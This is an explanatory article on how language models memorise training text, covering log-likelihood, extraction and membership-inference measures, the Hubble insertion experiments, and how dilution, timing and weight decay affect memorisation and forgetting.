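# Memorisation in language models: how it depends on data dilution and model size, and what it does to the likelihood of related unseen facts

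## What the question is and how insertion experiments answer it

A language model has memorised a training text if training on that text leaves the model able to reproduce it, or makes the text much more probable under the model than it would otherwise have been. A further question is whether memorising a text also raises the probability the model gives to facts that the text implies but never states. Someone's chats, for example, might imply their hobbies or the music they dislike. In Hubble, a suite of language models trained to study memorisation, the probability of those facts fell as memorisation of the chats grew stronger.

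Memorisation matters in practice because language models train mostly on web text, which includes copyrighted books, personal details and answers to the tests used to grade the models. Facts that nobody wrote down can also be hard to keep private, because a filter that deletes addresses and birthdates from the training data does not protect a trait that a reader could guess from a conversation.

### Tokens, probabilities and log-likelihood

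A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are the units the program splits text into, such as common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers in its internal matrices. A "1B" model has about a billion parameters.

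Training sets these numbers by working through a large collection of text, the training corpus, and comparing the model's probabilities at each position with the token that follows. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define the loss at each position as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. A text that appears many times in the corpus therefore pushes the weights towards its wording many times.

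The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Take "she plays chess", with one token per word and with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.5, gives "plays" 0.2 after "she", and gives "chess" 0.1 after "she plays". The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Products of this kind soon become too small to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. The natural logarithms of the three numbers are −0.693, −1.609 and −2.303, and their sum, −4.605, is the log-likelihood of the text. Dividing by the three tokens gives −1.535, the normalised log-likelihood. In general, for a text of n tokens:

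normalised log-likelihood = (1/n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token n | all earlier tokens)]

A value of zero would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and values closer to zero mean that the text is more predictable to the model. Suppose that, after training on many copies of the sentence, the three probabilities rise to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is now 0.648, the log-likelihood is −0.434 and the normalised value is −0.145. The gain of 1.39 per token means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities has increased about fourfold. For a text that follows a prompt, the calculation is the same, but we count only the tokens after the prompt, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

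The log-likelihood is divided by length because each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by another number below one. A six-token sentence whose tokens were as predictable as those in the first example would have a log-likelihood of −9.21, twice as far from zero, but the same normalised value. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note on scoring test answers, points out that raw scores favour short answers for this reason. It also warns that a per-token average depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so two models could give every string the same probability and still get different averages. The Hubble models share one tokeniser, so comparisons among them avoid this problem.

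A language model assigns a log-likelihood to a particular wording, so a true statement in odd phrasing can easily score lower than a false one in common words. This matters a good deal when the statement is a fact about a person.

### Why ordinary models cannot settle the question

A search for texts to which an existing model gives a high likelihood will find both texts that its training corpus contained many times and texts that are easy to guess. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists strings that a model completed without error, including "lorem ipsum" text, a series of consecutive dates from July 2014 and a list of numbered variables in program code. A model can continue a series of dates without having memorised any particular document.

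How often this misleads people is clear from Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They examined sequences that Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, could reproduce word for word. Of these, 94 per cent occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The other 6 per cent looked like texts that the model had memorised after very little exposure, so the researchers sorted them by hand:

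- 54 per cent were templates whose variable part usually stood in the prompt already.
- 21 per cent were variants of other texts, with different spacing or punctuation, which a search for exact strings had failed to count.
- 17 per cent followed an obvious pattern, such as an ordered series of numbers.
- 8 per cent combined frequent patterns by a rule that the prompt made plain.

In some cases, a version of the model saved before it had trained on the sequence could already produce it. *Position* (2026), a later review of research on training, likewise treats apparent memorisation after one exposure as mostly reconstruction.

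The confusion is worse for related facts. Suppose a user's chats about dogs were in the training corpus, and the model gives a high probability to the statement that this user likes dogs. Plenty of people like dogs, so a model that had never trained on those chats might give the statement the same probability. Finding out whether the chats raised the probability requires comparing the two models.

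### What insertion adds

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) defines memorisation as the difference between two potential outcomes, which are how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well it would have predicted the text without that training. Only one of these outcomes exists for any one model. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) addressed this by training many models, each on a random part of the data. For each text, the researchers took the average next-token accuracy of the models that had trained on it and subtracted the average for the models that had not. Both groups predict an easy text well, so the subtraction removes the effect of the text's easiness. This method is impractical for large models because training one dozens of times is too expensive.

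Researchers can use less compute by adding the texts deliberately. Huang and colleagues started two models from the same saved state and continued training them on the same data, except that one also received new passages at regular intervals. The passages came from web pages more recent than the original corpus, so earlier training could not have included them. After a single exposure, in a batch of 128 training examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at best about 12 consecutive tokens of a passage. When the tokens were shuffled into a meaningless order, it could reproduce about 5. With equal exposure, then, the model memorises orderly text better than disorderly text. An experiment would therefore overstate the effect of repetition if the texts that are easier to memorise also happened to be repeated more often.

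Random assignment guards against this. If a random draw decides how many copies of each text go into the corpus, the texts with many copies and the texts with few will be about equally easy to predict on average. Some experimenters also balance the groups by hand. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) measured how predictable its book excerpts were beforehand, spread them evenly over 12 groups of 2,810, and trained 3B models on about 103 billion tokens with between 1 and 128 exposures per excerpt. The training corpus for *Apertus* (2025), a family of open models meant for general use, also contains sequences from Project Gutenberg books that the developers inserted between 1 and 128 times.

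### The core Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight core models, one for each combination of model size (1B or 8B parameters, more exactly 1.2 or 8.3 billion), corpus length (100 or 500 billion tokens) and type of training data (standard or perturbed). They trained the standard models on the corpus alone, and the perturbed models on the same corpus plus texts inserted in a known number of copies. Allegro Lab, the group behind *Hubble*, describes the models as "minimal pairs" and has released them all, along with their data and intermediate states.

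The corpus is English web text from a filtered collection called DCLM, and the shorter corpus consists of the first 100 billion tokens of the longer one. The inserted texts fall into three domains, and most of them imitate something that a developer would rather a model did not memorise. For copyright:

- Gutenberg passages are 1,000-character extracts from Project Gutenberg books, some from popular titles with over 5,000 downloads and some from titles with under 100.
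- Wikipedia passages have the same length and come from articles newer than the base corpus.
- MRPC consists of pairs of news sentences with the same meaning, of which one, picked at random, went into the training data.
- PAWS consists of similar pairs, based on Wikipedia and on questions from the website Quora, that differ through swapped words or a round trip through translation.

For privacy:

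- YAGO biographies describe invented people in a fixed template, giving each one a nationality, birthplace, university, birthdate, email address, occupation and identification number.
- ECtHR biographies are the opening sentences of records from the European Court of Human Rights, which introduce the applicant.
- Personachat chats are conversations in which each participant acted out a persona, a short list of traits that never went into the training data, and in which a random username replaces the name of one speaker.

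For test contamination:

- PopQA has open questions about facts, with their answers.
- WinoGrande has sentences in which the reader must work out which of two things a gap or pronoun refers to, and it appears both as completed sentences and as multiple-choice questions.
- MMLU has four-way multiple-choice questions from 57 fields.
- HellaSwag has everyday scenes with the correct continuation out of four.
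- PIQA has questions of physical common sense with two possible answers.
- ELLie has sentences that omit words for the reader to supply.
- MUNCH has sentences with an apt metaphor, each of which the test sets against a version with an ill-fitting synonym.

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer levels for the smaller datasets. For every text with 256 copies, there were roughly 2 with 64, 5 with 16, 10 with 4, 10 with one and 28 with none. They could use so few texts with 256 copies because predictions for heavily memorised texts vary little, so a small group gives a precise average.

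The insertion imitates ordinary training data. A model trains on sequences of 2,048 tokens, each made up of several documents joined end to end. The experimenters picked a sequence at random, placed the inserted text between two documents, and trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the inserted text. No sequence received more than one insertion. The standard and perturbed models therefore trained on nearly the same material in nearly the same order.

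| | 100B corpus | 500B corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted tokens, counting all copies | 79.9 million | 79.9 million |
| Proportion of all tokens | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Proportion of sequences with an inserted text | 1.67% | 0.34% |
| Inserted texts per batch of 1,024 sequences | 17 | 3.4 |

These are small amounts. A passage of 250 tokens with 256 copies comes to 64,000 tokens, or about one token in every 1.6 million of the shorter corpus. Its share of the longer corpus is five times smaller, and the models trained on that corpus memorised it less. The small total also helps keep the comparison between standard and perturbed models fair. Earlier work had found that a model can deteriorate markedly when repeated data exceeds 3 per cent of its corpus, and a model that had become worse at English would give lower probabilities to everything, including unstated traits. Wei and colleagues found no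 such damage on general tests. For example, the standard and perturbed 1B models trained on 500 billion tokens both scored 0.72 on a set of easy science questions.

A count of inserted copies is of little use if the web text already contains the passage, so the experimenters searched the corpus for matches. They looked for the full text of insertions up to 40 tokens long, and for runs half the length of longer ones. For example, a document matched a 200-token passage if it shared certain 100-token stretches with it. They removed 7,540 matching documents, less than 0.002 per cent of the corpus. For short test questions, this would have removed too many documents, so they dropped any question that matched instead.

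### What the design allows, and where it falls short

A researcher can compare the same text across two models, subtracting its likelihood under the standard model from its likelihood under the perturbed model of the same size and corpus length. A researcher can also compare texts within one model, for example the average likelihood of texts with 16 copies and of texts with none. The second comparison relies on the random draw having produced similar groups, which the standard models can be used to check. Wei and colleagues tested how well a model's loss separates texts with 256 copies from texts with none, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For passages from unpopular books, the 8B perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 1.0. The matching standard model, which had trained on neither group, scored 0.545, so the groups differed very little before insertion.

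The corpora contain no copies of any persona. The experiment varies the number of copies of the chat behind each persona and measures how the persona's likelihood changes.

These experiments assume that the inserted texts do not affect one another. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) define experiments in one training run as independent if the distribution of each outcome does not depend on which of the others take place. They ran ten experiments in a single run, after finding no sign of interference among them in short trial runs. They did find interference between benchmarks. Training on the answers to one set of science questions, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on a harder set, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 percentage points.

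For Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, inserting only the copyright texts in one, only the privacy texts in another and only the test sets in the third. Each behaved like the full perturbed model on its own domain, which is good evidence that book passages do not affect the memorisation of chats. The experiment does not show whether texts within a domain affect each other, since the privacy-only model was still trained on both biographies and chats. They did not run this check at 8B or at 500 billion tokens.

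The random draw caused a problem for one dataset, ELLie, because many of its items share their first sentence and items with the same sentence were put at different copy levels. The standard models scored near zero on ELLie, while the perturbed models got more than half the items right even among those with no copies. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie is of no use for studying dilution. The search for matches catches shared wording but misses documents that state the same thing in other words. The standard models trained on those documents too, so the comparison between models remains valid, but the corpus may contain something similar to an item that was never inserted.

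The larger limits concern scale. Two model sizes and two corpus lengths can show the direction of an effect, but not the shape of the curve or where it levels off. Each combination was also trained only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance between runs. Llama 3, a commercial model whose architecture Hubble borrows, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the longer Hubble corpus. Commercial chat models also go through later training on instructions and human preferences, which the Hubble models did not.

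## How strongly a model has memorised a text

Memorisation strength is how much more likely or reproducible a text is because the model trained on it. Measuring it requires a score for the text and an estimate of what that score would have been if the model hadn't trained on it. Suppose a model gives a passage a log-likelihood of −1.2 per token. If a similar model that never trained on the passage gives it −1.3, the passage was easy to predict anyway and memorisation is weak. If the similar model gives it −3.0, training on the passage has made a typical token about six times as probable.

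### Estimating the score without the exposure

One way to get the estimate is to score the same text under models that did not train on it. According to the 2024 survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, the experiments in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* used 400 models. The texts with the largest differences in score were mostly unusual, such as passages in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual text. This makes sense, since a model can learn little about such texts from the rest of a corpus.

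A single pair of models can stand in for the 400. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy and memorisation, shows that the difference between the two models is right on average if each text has an even chance of being in the first model's training data and the second model trains in the same way on the remaining texts. Any one difference is noisy, because it also depends on how the texts happened to be split and on chance variation between training runs. Averaging over hundreds of texts, as Hubble allows, removes much of the noise particular to each text, but none of the noise that affects a whole run.

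Hubble's pairs also differ from the ones in that proof, because the standard model trained on none of the inserted texts. The YAGO biographies all follow one template. Wei and colleagues found that the perturbed models gave a higher likelihood than the standard models even to biographies with no copies, because they had learned the template from the other biographies. For a biography with 16 copies, the difference between the two models therefore includes the gain from knowing the template as well as the gain from memorising that person's details.

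Comparing biographies with 16 copies and biographies with none within the perturbed model removes the template effect, since both groups gain from the template. Hubble's random assignment makes this comparison fair. Most models come with no such experiment built in, and for these Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a test based on matched texts:

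1. Collect texts that the model cannot have trained on but that otherwise resemble the texts of interest, for example Wikipedia entries written after the training data ends.
2. Score all of them, and set a threshold that very few exceed. With 5,000 unseen texts and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the threshold is the fifth-highest score.
3. Call a training text memorised only if it scores above the threshold.

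They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters and a public training corpus. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, took the most probable token at each step, and checked whether the next 10 tokens matched the passage exactly. The model succeeded on 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data and 1.84 per cent of unseen passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens to produce, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the only unseen passage the model reproduced contained text that was also in the training data.

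A model can also reproduce a text by copying it from the prompt, without having memorised it. When Cooper and colleagues told a version of OLMo tuned to follow instructions to repeat a text word for word, it did so for 70.1 per cent of training texts and 70.6 per cent of unseen ones. Someone who tested only the training texts might have mistaken this for extensive memorisation.

A test that uses matched texts can be wrong if the texts are poorly matched. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, WikiMIA, that also separated seen from unseen Wikipedia articles by date. Later analyses found that clues to the date were enough to tell the two groups apart. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching is a best effort. If the newer articles are harder to predict for reasons other than being unseen, the threshold will be too low and the test will overestimate memorisation. It will underestimate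 memorisation if some of the "unseen" articles quote older text, because the threshold will then be too high.

### Normalised log-likelihood

Log-likelihood is the most direct of these measures. Computing it requires the exact text and the probability the model gives each token. Services that return only generated text do not provide these probabilities. Log-likelihood can be computed for any text, including texts the model would never produce, and it can show small changes in memorisation.

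The main fault of average log-likelihood is that it does not show which tokens changed. For example, a 20-token sentence might contain 19 template tokens and one secret surname. Before training, the template tokens have a log-likelihood of −1 each and the surname has −6, for an average of −1.25. After training on many similar sentences, the template tokens rise to −0.1 each and the surname stays at −6. The average improves greatly, to about −0.4, but the model still gives the surname a probability of only 0.25 per cent.

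Wei and colleagues divide log-likelihood by sequence length but don't state whether they measure length in tokens, characters or bytes. The axis for passages from unpopular books runs from about −0.6 to 0 in one of their plots and from −8 to −4 in another, which suggests that the unit changes. Their plots are therefore good evidence of which texts a model assigns higher likelihood, but not of how many times more likely a typical token has become.

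### Loss-based choice

In a loss-based choice, the experimenter supplies several candidate answers and counts the one with the highest likelihood as the model's choice. For the paraphrase pairs in Hubble, the candidates are the sentence that was inserted into the training data and a paraphrase that was not. The perturbed models began to assign a higher likelihood to the inserted sentence at as few as 4 copies. For most details in the biographies, there are 10 candidate values, one of which is correct.

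This test works well for facts, because the candidates can share a prompt and differ only in the detail that matters. Implausible wrong answers make a model look as if it has memorised something, so its score should be compared with the standard model's rather than with chance. If the standard model already does well, memorisation can raise the score only slightly. On MUNCH, the metaphor test, even the standard models chose correctly more than 96 per cent of the time. Common phrases can also score highest just because they are common. One of the scoring methods that Wei and colleagues use corrects for this by subtracting each candidate's log-likelihood without the prompt.

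A model's choice among candidate answers depends only on how they rank. Suppose the correct answer has a log-likelihood of −2.0 and the next most likely answer has −2.2, and further training lowers them to −2.6 and −3.5. The model now picks the correct answer by a wider margin, even though that answer has become less likely. Accuracy and likelihood can therefore move in opposite directions, which is a reason to measure both when the text is a persona.

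### Verbatim continuation

One way to measure memorisation is to prompt the model with the opening of a text and compare its continuation with the original. Wei and colleagues did this for the passages in Hubble, using a 50-token opening and a 100-token continuation. They counted exact matches and computed ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. For biographies, they checked whether the correct detail appeared in the output.

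Testing for verbatim continuation requires no access to the model's probabilities. A long exact match is also easy to understand and hard to explain away, so it is often the evidence people care about in copyright disputes. However, an exact-match test gives a score of zero both to a continuation with one wrong word and to complete nonsense.

The result also depends on how the program picks each token. If it always takes the most probable one, it reproduces a text if and only if the correct token ranks first at every step. Suppose a text has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.4, and every alternative is less probable. This method reproduces the text exactly, whereas random sampling has about a 1 in 80 quintillion chance of doing so. Another text might have 49 tokens that are almost certain and one that is slightly less probable than an alternative. Always taking the most probable token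 would never reproduce that text, although its average log-likelihood is much higher.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method guesses "yes" for texts whose loss is below some cut-off. Each score that Wei and colleagues report is the chance that a method rates a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, and the score does not depend on a cut-off.

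For passages from unpopular books, the loss of the 8B perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens gave scores of 0.539 at one copy, 0.556 at 4, 0.732 at 16 and 0.996 at 64. The standard model's scores stayed between 0.486 and 0.545. This method therefore could not distinguish the effect of one copy from chance, and it detected very little effect from 4 copies.

Membership inference means guessing whether a model was trained on a given text, and it requires unseen texts for comparison. Once nearly every guess is right, it cannot show that texts with 256 copies in the training data are more strongly memorised than texts with 64. It is also harder than detecting an average difference, because a shift in likelihood too small to identify any one passage can still be clear in the average of a thousand.

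The scores also depend on the method. Wei and colleagues also tried MinK%++, which focuses on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, after adjusting for its uncertainty at each position. This method scored 0.813 at 16 copies, better than plain loss, but 0.949 at 256 copies, where plain loss had a perfect score.

### Why the measures disagree

For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in log-likelihood at 4 copies. Exact reproduction showed no difference until 16. The reason is mostly arithmetic, because the chance of sampling a passage word for word is the product of its token probabilities. Some invented values show the effect over 50 tokens:

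| Average log-likelihood per token | Typical probability of each token | Chance of sampling all 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 8% | about 5 in 10⁵⁵ |
| −0.5 | 61% | about 1 in 72 billion |
| −0.05 | 95% | 8% |

The log-likelihood rises greatly from the first row to the second, but someone who sampled continuations and looked for exact matches would find none in either case. Nearly all of the change in exact reproduction comes between the second row and the third, where the log-likelihood moves by less than half a unit. The two measures differ more over longer passages. Over 100 tokens, the length Wei and colleagues used, the 8 per cent in the last row falls to 0.7 per cent.

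The gap is just as wide for real books. Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to overlapping 50-token stretches of *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, given the 50 tokens before each stretch. Their baseline was the highest probability for any stretch of a later novel by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. Stretches that beat the baseline covered 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but those the model would almost certainly produce within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3 per cent.

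The baselines for the tested books were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The upper value corresponds to a typical token probability of about 38 per cent, which is far above random guessing. But a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a stretch at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. A single novel is a rough baseline with no known error rate. Still, the method does not flag everything in the training data. For *Killer Instinct*, a thriller that was also in the training data, only one stretch exceeded the baseline.

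Shorter tests create the opposite problem, because many short continuations are predictable even to a model that hasn't memorised them. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model reproduced ten times as many training passages when it had to produce 10 tokens as when it had to produce 50. But to keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent, the probability threshold for counting a passage as memorised had to be 0.95 for 10 tokens, compared with about 0.000009 for 50. After subtracting the false-alarm rate, Cooper and colleagues counted fewer passages as memorised on the short test (1.06 per cent) than on the long one (2.64 per cent).

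The number of copies needed for a text to count as memorised depends on the measure. Reproduction is usually more relevant to questions about copyright. Log-likelihood is better for finding out whether training has changed the probability of a fact at all, because it shows changes long before the model would produce the fact unprompted.

### Texts that models reproduce without having trained on them

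If memorisation is defined as a difference, a text that a model can reproduce exactly may not count as memorised. Replicating an earlier study, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a saved state of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and looked for documents whose first 25 tokens led it to produce the next 25 exactly. They picked 1,000 of these sequences, replaced every training example that contained one of them word for word, and trained a new model of the same size on 210 billion tokens. The new model could still complete 74.4 per cent of the removed sequences, according to their main text, though their appendix says only that the figure was above 60 per cent. The earlier study had found about 40 per cent.

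A test of verbatim continuation alone would class these sequences as memorised. However, the original model did only modestly better than a model that never trained on those exact strings, so the exact copies contributed little to its success.

Many of the sequences came from software licences and other boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's invitation to search for relatives with a given surname. Such texts exist in thousands of versions that differ in a name or a date. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed only exact occurrences, so the new model was presumably trained on many of the other versions. Cooper and colleagues argue that a near-copy should count as the same text. By that standard, the new model was trained on the sequences, and its success counts as memorisation.

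Both views fit the definition, provided one states which text was removed from the comparison model's training data. Removing only the exact string measures what that string contributed. If its near-copies were removed too, the comparison would measure the contribution of the wording in all its versions, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether a model has memorised a licence. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not remove the near-copies, so it is unclear how many of the completions came from them and how many were easy to guess. Some were probably easy to guess, since the target was only 25 tokens long.

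Hubble is less exposed to this problem because its search for matches also found documents that shared only part of an inserted passage. Some inserted details, such as the random 32-character identification numbers in the biographies, are very unlikely to have near-copies on the web.

### Why a measurement gives a lower bound

Each of these tests examines only certain wordings after certain prompts, so a different prompt may bring out something that the first one missed. For example, after training on many copies, the perturbed models could choose the right identification number from a list, and could write it out when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. When the prompt contained only the person's name, they continued with a generic statement. An experimenter who had tried only the name would have concluded that the models had not memorised the number.

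Wei and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds on what the models have memorised. A score above the baseline shows that the model holds at least that much information about the text, but a score at the baseline shows only that the test found nothing. Log-likelihood has the same limitation because it covers one wording at a time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) allows for memorisation that a particular test misses, since it defines memorisation as the ability to reconstruct training data by examining the model in any way. Extraction, in which the text appears in the model's output, is only one such way.

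A raw score includes text the model could predict without having memorised it, so it is not a lower bound on memorisation. OLMo could continue 7.54 per cent of Wikipedia passages for 10 tokens, but that figure overestimates memorisation, and only the part above the baseline should be counted as memorised. Even that part can be too high by chance when it is estimated from one pair of models.

Prompting a model with a text's own opening can overestimate how much of the text an attacker could recover and still underestimate how much the weights contain. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls the memorisation found this way a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover. Most attackers do not have the opening of the text they are after, so they will usually get less than a researcher who does.

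## Dilution by other training data

Two models can train on the same number of copies of a text and memorise it to very different degrees if one of them trains on much more other text. Distinguishing the number of copies from their share of the training data and the spacing between them helps explain why.

### Copies, share and spacing

A text's share is the total size of its copies relative to the whole corpus. Its spacing is the average amount of training between one copy and the next. The usual unit for spacing is the update, a single adjustment of the model's weights. In Hubble, each update follows a batch of about 2 million tokens, so training took 48,000 updates on the 100-billion-token corpus and 238,500 on the 500-billion-token corpus. For a passage of 250 tokens, this gives:

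| Copies | Share of 100B corpus | Spacing in 100B run | Share of 500B corpus | Spacing in 500B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 token in 25 million | 3,000 updates | 1 token in 125 million | 14,900 updates |
| 64 | 1 in 6.3 million | 750 updates | 1 in 31 million | 3,700 updates |
| 256 | 1 in 1.6 million | 190 updates | 1 in 7.8 million | 930 updates |

The spacings are averages, because Wei and colleagues put the copies at random positions.

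Dilution both lowers a text's share of the training data and widens the spacing between its copies. Experimenters can change the spacing alone by bunching the copies together in one part of the run, but they can lower the share only by lengthening the corpus or removing copies. Every experiment on dilution therefore changes something else as well, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Equal copies in a longer corpus

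Hubble's two 8B perturbed models trained on the same inserted texts, with the same number of copies of each. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation of passages, biographies and test questions grew more slowly with the number of copies in the model trained on 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, that model showed less memorisation on nearly all of the tests.

On the shorter corpus, a few copies were often enough for memorisation. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8B model could supply a missing detail with almost 100 per cent accuracy when the prompt contained the others. For the PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA test questions, even one copy raised accuracy.

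The 8B model still memorised texts with many copies when it was trained on the longer corpus. When Wei and colleagues used its loss for membership inference on biographies, the score was 0.538 at one copy, little better than chance, but rose to 0.652 at 4 copies, 0.897 at 16 and a perfect 1.0 at 64. For MMLU questions, the scores at the same numbers of copies were 0.529, 0.628, 0.857 and 1.0. These scores are for the longer corpus only, so they don't measure how much dilution reduced memorisation.

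### Diluting until the gain disappears

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested greater dilution in smaller models. They measured training length in multiples of the Chinchilla budget, about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computation. For a model with 124 million parameters, one budget is about 2.5 billion tokens.

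They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice tests at random positions in a corpus of web text, with between 4 and 144 copies of each, and held back another 10,000 questions. They then subtracted the model's accuracy on the held-back questions from its accuracy on the inserted ones. Longer training improves accuracy on both groups, so the subtraction removes most of the general improvement.

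At twice the Chinchilla budget, training on 12 copies of each question raised the 124-million-parameter model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. At 15 times the budget, the difference was within the margin of error. Between the two runs, each question's share of the training data fell by a factor of 7.5, and the average distance between copies grew from about 0.4 billion tokens to 3.1 billion. The effect may not start to decline straight away, since 12 copies added only 14.7 points in a separate series of runs at exactly the Chinchilla budget.

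The subtraction would underestimate memorisation if the inserted questions helped the model answer the held-back ones. Bordt and colleagues found and removed many near-duplicates in the tests, such as two PIQA questions about how to close a cabinet. To check that this had worked, they compared a model trained on many copies of the inserted questions with one trained on none. The two models scored 42.2 and 41.9 per cent on the 10,000 held-back questions, a difference well within chance.

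At 15 times the budget, 12 copies no longer affected the test score. Some memorisation may have remained, because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first.

Many recent models are trained far beyond the Chinchilla budget. Bordt and colleagues put OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the budget and Llama 3 70B at more than 10 times. By the same rule, Hubble's 8B models were trained on only about 0.6 and 3 times their budget. This may be one reason they still memorised so much on the longer corpus.

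### Forgetting between and after copies

Dilution seems to reduce memorisation mainly through forgetting. Training on a copy of a text raises the likelihood the model assigns to it, and training on other data then lowers that likelihood. The more other data there is between two copies, the more of the gain from the first is lost before training reaches the second.

To observe this directly, Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model for 15 Chinchilla budgets and inserted all the copies of the questions during the second one. The difference in loss between inserted and held-back questions peaked when the insertions stopped. After one more budget of other text, it was much smaller, although the model still did better on inserted questions, however many copies had been inserted. After five more budgets, the difference in accuracy was gone, even for questions inserted 144 times.

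Wei and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in 1B Hubble models, which they tested every 2,000 updates. They looked at texts inserted 256 times, all during one part of training. The normalised log-likelihood of Wikipedia passages rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined. The models' preference for the inserted version of a news sentence over its paraphrase followed the same pattern.

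Forgetting depends on new text as well as further updates. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the insertions, forgetting stalled and some of the difference in loss remained. They suggest this is why some earlier studies, which trained on one dataset several times, found that models never forget certain examples.

The effect also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues trained a saved state of OLMo-7B on four test sets, with four copies of each question, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. They then continued ordinary training for 25,000 updates, or 13 per cent of the remaining run, and the model lost 87 per cent of that gain. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the gains on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were no longer significant.

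Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found the same pattern in four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on another 25 billion tokens and put five copies of mathematics and programming test questions into the first 2 billion. The copies inflated the test scores at first, but the inflation shrank as training continued and was sometimes close to zero by the end.

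Most of this evidence comes from test questions, and Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings and unique personal details at a different rate.

### Copies early or late in the run

Hubble includes six further 1B models that are relevant here because their inserted texts include passages and biographies. Wei and colleagues trained each on 100 billion tokens but confined the insertions to one part of the run, a single quarter for four models and a single half for two. The number of copies and their share of the training data were the same as in the ordinary perturbed model, so only the timing and spacing differed. A text inserted 16 times appeared about every 750 updates within a quarter, instead of every 3,000 across the whole run.

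When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the model had not memorised the texts by the end. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than the ordinary perturbed model did, and the texts were easier to extract.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. However, a developer who can identify sensitive text well enough to move it could usually delete it instead, so the advice is most useful for text the developer wants to keep. Other prompts might also have recovered some of the early texts. There are no timing runs at 8B.

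### How later updates remove a text

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a setting in the common training algorithm AdamW. At each update, AdamW shrinks every weight by a tiny proportion and then takes a step that lowers the loss on recent batches. The learning rate controls the size of the step and, together with the weight decay setting, the amount of shrinkage. Every later update therefore reduces what an earlier step contributed to the weights. After T more updates, the fraction left is:

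fraction left = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

Here γ is the learning rate at each update and λ is the weight decay setting, which is 0.1 in Hubble. The learning rate climbs to 0.0004 early in training and then falls along a cosine curve to 0.00004, averaging about 0.00022. Weight decay thus shrinks the weights by about 0.002 per cent in a typical update. By this formula, about 35 per cent of an update made at the very start remains after the 48,000 updates of the shorter run, and about 0.5 per cent after the 238,500 updates of the longer run.

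The timing runs suggest that weight decay is only part of the explanation. By the same formula, 53 per cent of a step taken at the end of the first quarter would still be in the weights when training finished, yet the final model had not memorised the texts from that quarter. Later updates must have undone much of the effect in some other way.

Experiments by Bordt and colleagues point to the same conclusion. They took a model that had memorised test questions and continued training it with four different weight decay settings. The model forgot the questions sooner at higher settings, and at all four it forgot faster than the formula predicts. They also found that a model can forget without any weight decay.

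The other cause is probably conflict between texts. Hedderich (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined how memorised sequences gained and lost likelihood during the training of the Pythia models. Each training text pushes the weights in a direction that makes that text more likely. For sequences with many copies in the corpus, other data often pushed against that direction, so the models forgot the sequences. The lower layers were the most involved. This conflict would also explain why such sequences need so many copies to be memorised.

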